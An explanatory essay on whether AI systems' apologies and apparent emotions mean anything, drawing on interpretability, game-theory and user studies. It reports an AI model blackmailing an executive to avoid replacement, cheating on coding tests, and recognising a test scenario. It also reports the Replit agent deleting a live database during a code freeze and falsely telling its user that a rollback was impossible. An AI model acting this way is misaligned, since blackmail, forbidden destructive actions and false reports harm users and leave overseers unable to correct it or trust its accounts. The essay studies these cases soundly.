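The researchers strengthened or weakened the patterns during two tests of misconduct to see whether this changed Claude's behaviour. In the first, Claude played a company's email assistant that was about to be replaced. It learned from the emails that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test and did not attempt blackmail.

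| Change to the early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| Less "desperate" or more "calm" | 0% |

In the second experiment, Claude had to write code that would pass a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. As the researchers raised the "desperate" pattern from well below its normal level to well above it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 percent. In one example with the pattern strengthened, Claude cheated although its working notes showed no sign of emotion.

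Sofroniew and colleagues call such internal states functional emotions, meaning that they affect behaviour as an emotion would, without claiming that the model feels anything. Anthropic's plain-language summary compares the model to an actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. This helps explain why "it is only playing a part" is a weak reply to these results, since a model playing a desperate character can do real damage if the part includes handling an insurer's email.

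### What the study found about guilt

There is less evidence on guilt and remorse. Sofroniew and colleagues give the most detail on their experiments with desperation, calm, anger, nervousness, happiness and sadness. The "guilty" pattern does make words such as "conscience", "shame" and "blamed" more likely. When the researchers strengthened it and the user wrote only "Hi, Claude", the model replied with a garbled confession to having disclosed information about Claude's training, although nothing of the kind had happened in the conversation.

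Another result may help explain why chatbots apologise so readily. Claude has separate patterns for the current speaker's emotions and the other party's. The pattern for an angry user most closely resembles the patterns for Claude itself being "sorry", "guilty", "docile" and "regretful", though the resemblance is moderate (0.31 to 0.36, where 1 means identical). When the researchers strengthened the angry-user pattern after a friendly greeting, Claude apologised for the inconvenience, even though it had made no error and the user was not angry.

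This is one example, and the patterns come from dialogues that Claude wrote, so they may reflect how Claude expects people to respond to anger. But the example fits ChatGPT's apology for the giraffe advice. It also gives Dunne a reason to discount the agent's apology, which may have been a response to her being upset rather than to the mistake.

A user's anger doesn't always have this effect. The researchers sent Claude hostile messages, including one in which a user blamed its advice for ruining a project. While Claude replied calmly, they found activity in a pattern associated with anger that a situation implies but no one expresses. They don't interpret this as hidden anger, partly because strengthening such patterns had little effect on blackmail.

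The "guilty" pattern also doesn't distinguish the driver from someone reading about him, which is the distinction that mattered most to Williams. Claude uses the same pattern for the user, fictional characters and itself. The pattern responded when a user wrote about forgetting a parent's birthday, and when Claude wrote a monologue for a fictional AI that had begun to pursue its own survival. Claude might combine the pattern with other information about who did what, but the study found no emotion patterns specific to Claude.

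The patterns also don't last the way regret does. They mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no clear evidence of a lasting emotional state when they looked for one. They suggest that a language model may not need one, because it can look back at earlier parts of the conversation whenever they become relevant. That would allow something like regret to recur within a conversation, whereas the lorry driver may think of the child years later without being reminded.

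To find out whether Claude has functional remorse, researchers could let it make a real mistake and discover it, check whether the "remorseful" or "guilty" pattern activates, and then suppress that pattern. If Claude became less likely to correct the mistake or warn the person affected, the pattern would serve part of the function that remorse serves in people. However, greater desperation made Claude more likely to cheat, so an insurer should not assume that an agent with stronger negative states would behave better. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that penalising a model for expressing such states might only teach it to conceal them.

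### Whether these states work like emotions

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think that "functional emotions" is the wrong name. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, they argue that an emotion has two functions in people and other animals, and that the evidence for both in Claude is mixed at best. They don't object that Claude has no body, and they don't require an emotion to be consciously felt.

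One function is to interpret a situation. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, depending on what it means to them. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude does something similar when it picks out what is emotionally significant in a conversation. But they object to treating a consistent pattern as the mark of an emotion, because brain studies have not found a consistent pattern for each human emotion. Fear seems to vary between people and occasions. They think a fixed "fear" pattern is more likely to be the model's *concept* of fear.

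They are right that a concept is not an emotion, but the contrast with the brain is weaker than it looks. Each of Claude's patterns is an average over 1,200 stories, which gives a single pattern even if individual cases vary a great deal. The method therefore can't show that Claude's fear is the same every time.

The other function of emotion is to reorganise how the whole system works. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. Guilt motivates people to repair harm they have caused. These changes last long enough to shape behaviour for a time and then fade. Goldenberg and Gross find nothing comparable in Claude, where every forward pass has the same structure. In their view, an emotion pattern influences the output in the same way as any other part of the context.

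A model with a fixed structure can still process things differently. Its wiring stays the same from one token to the next, but the weight it gives each earlier word depends on its current activity. When Yang and Jia made one of their much smaller models treat its answer as wrong, for example, it gave more weight to that answer and was more likely to continue writing about it. That was a change in belief rather than emotion, but it shows that an internal state can redirect a model's processing. Goldenberg and Gross would also accept changes in the type and likelihood of responses as evidence, and a rise in blackmail from 22 to 72 percent is surely such a change.

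Goldenberg and Gross have a stronger case on duration. In the blackmail test, the researchers sustained the desperation by adding it throughout the run, so the experiment shows what a sustained state would do, but not that Claude would sustain one by itself. Goldenberg and Gross would accept that a language model had emotions if its states produced lasting changes across several kinds of processing at once. They compare this to fear in a crowd, which can focus the group's attention and speed up its decisions even though no single body contains it.

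### Function and feeling

This dispute is about what the states do, and further experiments could settle much of it. Whether Claude feels anything is a separate question, which neither side claims to have answered. Sofroniew and colleagues note that some theorists think emotions fundamentally result from bodily states, such as a racing heart. No result about Claude's behaviour would convince people who accept that theory that Claude feels anything, but people who think an emotion consists entirely in what it does would need no other kind of evidence.

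Asking the model how it feels doesn't help much. Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened one emotion pattern at a time and asked Claude how it felt. On average, the matching emotion word became more likely. But in a sample answer with the "angry" pattern strengthened, Claude replied that it was functioning properly and ready to help. With the "guilty" pattern, it described itself as attentive and said it was unsure how deep its feelings went. As in Ferrara's experiments, the model could fail to report a state that researchers had put there, so its answers are weak evidence about feelings that nobody knows how to detect.

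## What an AI apology changes

Nobody can yet test whether Dunne's agent felt anything when it apologised. It is much easier to test whether an apology changes how the system behaves and how people treat it. If people start trusting the system again but its behaviour stays the same, the apology has done harm.

### Apologies in a game

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, studied how models behave after apologising in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the standard version of their game, the players received these penalty points, so lower numbers are better:

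| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 each | Player 10, partner 0 |
| Player defects | Player 0, partner 10 | 6 each |

A player does better by defecting, whatever the partner does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two other versions changed some of the penalties but kept this conflict.

Each of four commercial models played against a copy of itself. The researchers made up the result of the previous round and told both copies what each had supposedly chosen. Each copy decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason from a list that included remorse and repairing trust. The copies then saw each other's messages and chose again. In 7,680 of the 8,640 games, the copies also learned about an earlier round and who had apologised after it. In another 480, they could offer compensation.

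GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had supposedly defected, and rarely otherwise. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3 distinguished much less between the two cases. In the games with an earlier round, GPT-5.5 and Gemini were 95 and 97 percentage points more likely to apologise after exploiting their partner than after their partner had exploited them. Claude was only 14 points more likely to do so, and Mistral was 11 points *less* likely.

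Claude sometimes apologised even when both copies had cooperated. In the games with free apologies, it did this only in the version where mutual cooperation cost each copy 5 points, so it may have been expressing regret about a poor result, as people do. In the games with compensation, it apologised after mutual cooperation 10 times out of 30, and both copies defected next every time. One of its messages proposed "cooperating" by choosing the option that was defection, and claimed this would reduce both penalties when it would have raised them. Some of the mismatch between Claude's words and actions may therefore come from confusion about the game rather than deceit.

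The table shows what happened after free apologies.

| Model | Cooperated after apologising for exploiting its partner | Partner cooperated in those games | Cooperated after apologising for mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% |

These rates mean little unless we compare them with how often the same model cooperated when it didn't apologise. When Claude didn't apologise, it cooperated in only 41 percent of games after exploiting its partner and 51 percent after mutual defection, so its apologies were a fairly good sign that it would cooperate. Mistral's apologies were a bad sign, since after mutual defection it cooperated 94 percent of the time when it had not apologised and only 49 percent when it had. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised so consistently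 after defecting that there are almost no games without an apology to compare, and they might have cooperated just as often without apologising.

The stated reasons didn't help much either. When the models said they were apologising to repair trust after exploiting their partner, both copies of Claude cooperated next in about 74 percent of games, and both copies of Mistral in about 23 percent.

### What a payment adds

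A player loses no points by saying sorry, so one who plans to defect again can apologize as easily as one who plans to cooperate. Giving up points along with the apology can show which kind of player is apologizing. Suppose three rounds remain in the standard game, and both players will defect in all of them unless the partner forgives. If forgiven, a player who means to cooperate would gain 4 points a round, or 12 in total. A player who means to defect would gain 6 points once, before the partner stopped trusting it. Giving up 7 points to be forgiven is therefore worthwhile only for the player who means to cooperate.

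In the compensation games, an apologising model could take on some of its partner's penalty points. This is what the models did after exploiting their partner:

| Model | Apologies with a payment | Average payment | Model then cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 21% |
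| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

Mistral paid every time it apologized, but its partner almost never forgave it. Claude's paid apologies led to mutual cooperation less often than its unpaid ones (3 of 14 games, compared with 9 of 16), although these numbers are small. Gemini's results fit the theory better. Its partner always cooperated after a paid apology but defected after 18 of the 22 unpaid ones, even though Gemini cooperated after all of those too. The payment may have persuaded the partner, but Gemini chose when to pay, so something else about those games could explain the difference.

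Payment was probably such an uneven signal for two reasons. The average payments were too small to deter a cheat, who could gain at least 6 points in any version of the game. The games also ended after the next choice, and payments did not carry over into any later score, so a model that gave up 5 points lost nothing it would ever need. A court faces the same difficulty when it tries to penalise an agent with nothing at stake.

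Ufeoshi and colleagues don't claim to have measured sincerity, and their experiment couldn't have. It recorded only messages and choices, which can't show whether any internal state resembling remorse contributed to the models' behaviour. The models were also apologising for choices they had never made, much as ChatGPT apologised for its imaginary giraffe advice. A model that apologises, pays and then cooperates might be doing what people usually do in stories about such games.

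An insurer could compare how often its AI agent repeats an error after apologising for it with how often it does so after only correcting it. If the rates are the same, customers can't use the apology to predict how the agent will treat them next time.

### The Replit agent's account of itself

An incident from July 2025 shows what can happen when an agent apologises for real damage. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. Tom's Hardware reports that he had already complained of invented data and unauthorised changes, and had asked the agent to write an apology email, which he said contained lies or half-truths. On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing.

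In screenshots quoted by SFist (2025), the agent called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment", said it had "panicked", and admitted ignoring an instruction to show Lemkin all changes before making them. It also told him that he could not get the data back because rolling back to an earlier version was impossible.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion that the AI had admitted to. Its claim about the rollback was false. Lemkin tried one anyway and wrote, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that it had worked. According to The Stack, Replit's own quick-start guide described rollbacks as including database changes. As for the panic, nobody has published evidence of what was happening inside the model, and "I panicked" is a common excuse in human writing.

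The agent's error about the rollback made its own conduct look worse than it was. People tend to believe a confession because it goes against the speaker's interests, but that reasoning is unsafe with a model that may have nothing to lose by exaggerating. If Lemkin had trusted the agent, he might have given up on data he could recover in a few minutes.

The agent did none of the important repairs. Lemkin restored the data, according to Vanlightly's *Remediation*. Replit then separated its development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and worked on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change their code (Fortune, 2025). Masad also promised a refund and an investigation, NDTV reports. The apology email that the agent wrote before the deletion did not prevent it, but separating the databases protects customers even if the agent has learned nothing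 from the incident.

### Which apologies people prefer

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) asked 162 people to compare apologies from a fictional chatbot. Three of the researchers had argued in *Chatbot apologies* that a chatbot can't really apologise, but this study looked at how users respond to the words of an apology.

Participants read conversations in which a user called Alice caught the chatbot making a mistake. It suggested nursing or teaching to her because she was a woman, cited an article that didn't exist, or gave her the wrong time for a reservation. Participants then chose between two of three apologies:

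- A rote apology consisted of "I'm sorry" and the correction.
- An explanatory apology added a cause, such as a failure to account for time zones.
- An empathic apology added the effect on Alice, such as wasted time or confusion.

The correction was always the same, so only the apology differed. People preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones, and both to rote ones, overall and for the reservation error. For the biased career advice, they preferred the empathic apology to both others, and some thought blaming the training data was an excuse. For the invented article, none of the differences was statistically significant. Participants were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the invented article or the biased advice than after the reservation error.

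About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation. But they could not check whether it was true, because the researchers had written it. The study therefore measured how much people like a plausible explanation. Dunne's agent gave her a plausible explanation when it wrote that it had misread the plumber's report. A participant in this study might well have preferred that false apology to an honest "I'm sorry, we are checking your claim".

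The vignettes also presented a favorable case, in which the chatbot always fixed the mistake at once and Alice always thanked it. In many real cases, the user doesn't know whether the second answer is any better than the first.

People who enjoyed chatting with AI tended to choose empathic apologies, while those who wanted to understand and control a chatbot tended to choose explanatory ones. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that a personal assistant could learn its user's preferences and adapt its apologies, though they worry that chatbots' tendency to flatter would get in the way. A more direct danger is that an insurer could use the same information to send each customer the apology most likely to stop them complaining.

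### Whether people rely on the system again

Liking an AI's apology is different from relying on its advice again. Turel and Cui measured reliance directly in two experiments, according to *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI. Participants estimated weights from pictures or rated attractiveness, with advice from either an AI or a human expert. The adviser gave several accurate answers, made a large error, and then either apologised or said nothing.

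The measure of reliance was the weight people gave to the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 60 kg, hears 80 kg from an adviser and settles on 70 kg, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. After an error and an apology, this weight fell by an average of 0.45 for the AI adviser and 0.34 for the human one. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance or confidence. That seems sensible, since saying "sorry" doesn't show whether the next estimate will be better.

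In the weight task, an apology that gave a cause restored some reliance on the AI. It worked better when the AI blamed something external, such as the images it had received, than when it blamed its own limitations. Turel and Cui suggest that people see a machine's competence as fixed, so an admitted weakness seems permanent. But the evidence conflicts. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a small online study with 37 participants, people thought agents that accepted blame were more intelligent and likeable than those that shifted it. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* also notes that earlier studies disagree about whether an AI should take the blame.

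Even if blaming outside causes works, it is a worrying basis for design because the effect doesn't depend on the excuse being true. According to OwnYourAI, the research allows that a deceitful apology might be acceptable in special cases, such as keeping a driver calm while a navigation aid recovers. But if an insurer's agent falsely blamed Dunne's plumber, she would be worse off for believing it.

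Explanations can affect use more than they affect stated trust. TU Dortmund describes an experiment in which 261 people dealt with a conversational agent after a simulated failure. Explanations of the failure restored trust about as well as human-like attempts at repair, but people who got explanations were more likely to keep using the agent. A company that judged apologies only by customer surveys would have missed this difference. Continued use is also an incomplete measure, because customers can keep using a system that still makes the same mistakes.

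### Remorse written with a machine

Apologies can also lose value when a person uses AI to write them. The Otago Daily Times article *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters* describes a New Zealand woman facing sentence for burning down her rented house and assaulting first responders, among other offences. Her lawyer told the court that she had written letters of apology. The judge, Tom Gilbert, had asked two AI tools for a letter of remorse and got back something very similar to hers.

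Gilbert said AI was a good tool and that he didn't think badly of her for using it. But ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI* reports that he also said a computer-generated letter "does not really take me anywhere" in judging whether remorse is genuine. Her lawyer had asked for a 10 percent reduction for remorse, and Gilbert allowed 5 percent.

He started from 45 months in prison and took off 15 percent for her guilty pleas, 20 percent for her background and mental health, and 5 percent for remorse, which left 27 months. The full 10 percent for remorse would have shortened her sentence by a little over two more months. Besides the letters, he probably had another reason for caution, since she had offered to pay reparation but had saved nothing towards it.

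Gilbert's reasoning is similar to the argument about payments. A letter that takes effort to write is some evidence that the writer has thought about the harm. Once anyone can get a moving letter in seconds, such a letter is weaker evidence, even from someone who means it. The prosecutor accepted that using AI didn't show a lack of remorse. People who struggle with writing also have good reason to seek help.

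Castanet's *Judge suspects Kelowna prolific offender used AI to write court apology* reports that a Canadian judge, Justice Briana Hardwick, strongly suspected that a repeat offender had used AI to write his apology, but accepted the sentiment as his own. She was more troubled that he had broken similar promises before.

People are suspicious of AI-written messages far outside the courts, too. Deccan Chronicle's *When Algorithms Decide Sentences and Fly Planes* cites research by the psychologist Jim Everett in which about 4,000 participants tended to see AI-assisted writing as less authentic and trustworthy. An insurer that had a human manager sign an AI-written apology to Dunne might therefore make things worse if she found out. She would probably mind less if the letter came with a payment.

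### Acknowledging an error without winning unearned trust

An AI system that never admitted mistakes would be worse than one that apologised too much, because users need to know which answer was wrong so they can stop relying on it. In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to take ownership of its mistakes and try to learn from them, without excessive anxiety or self-flagellation. OpenAI's confession training aims more narrowly to get a model to report what it did wrong, even when the user hasn't noticed.

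Both approaches seem better than training a model to sound sorry. The Replit agent's dramatic language did not help Lemkin, who needed an accurate account of what he could recover. But because a model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, any lasting correction depends mostly on its developer or the company using it.

A useful acknowledgement for Dunne would be something like: "We rejected your claim because of a wrong photo label. We have corrected it and are reconsidering your claim." This names the cause and commits the insurer to something she can check. The agent could draft the message but shouldn't send it until a person or another program has confirmed the cause and reopened the claim.

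The promise to be more careful in future needs the same treatment. The insurer's software could block any such promise unless the company had recorded a specific change, such as a new check on photo labels. If the company had recorded no change, the agent could still tell Dunne that the decision was wrong and name someone who can correct it.
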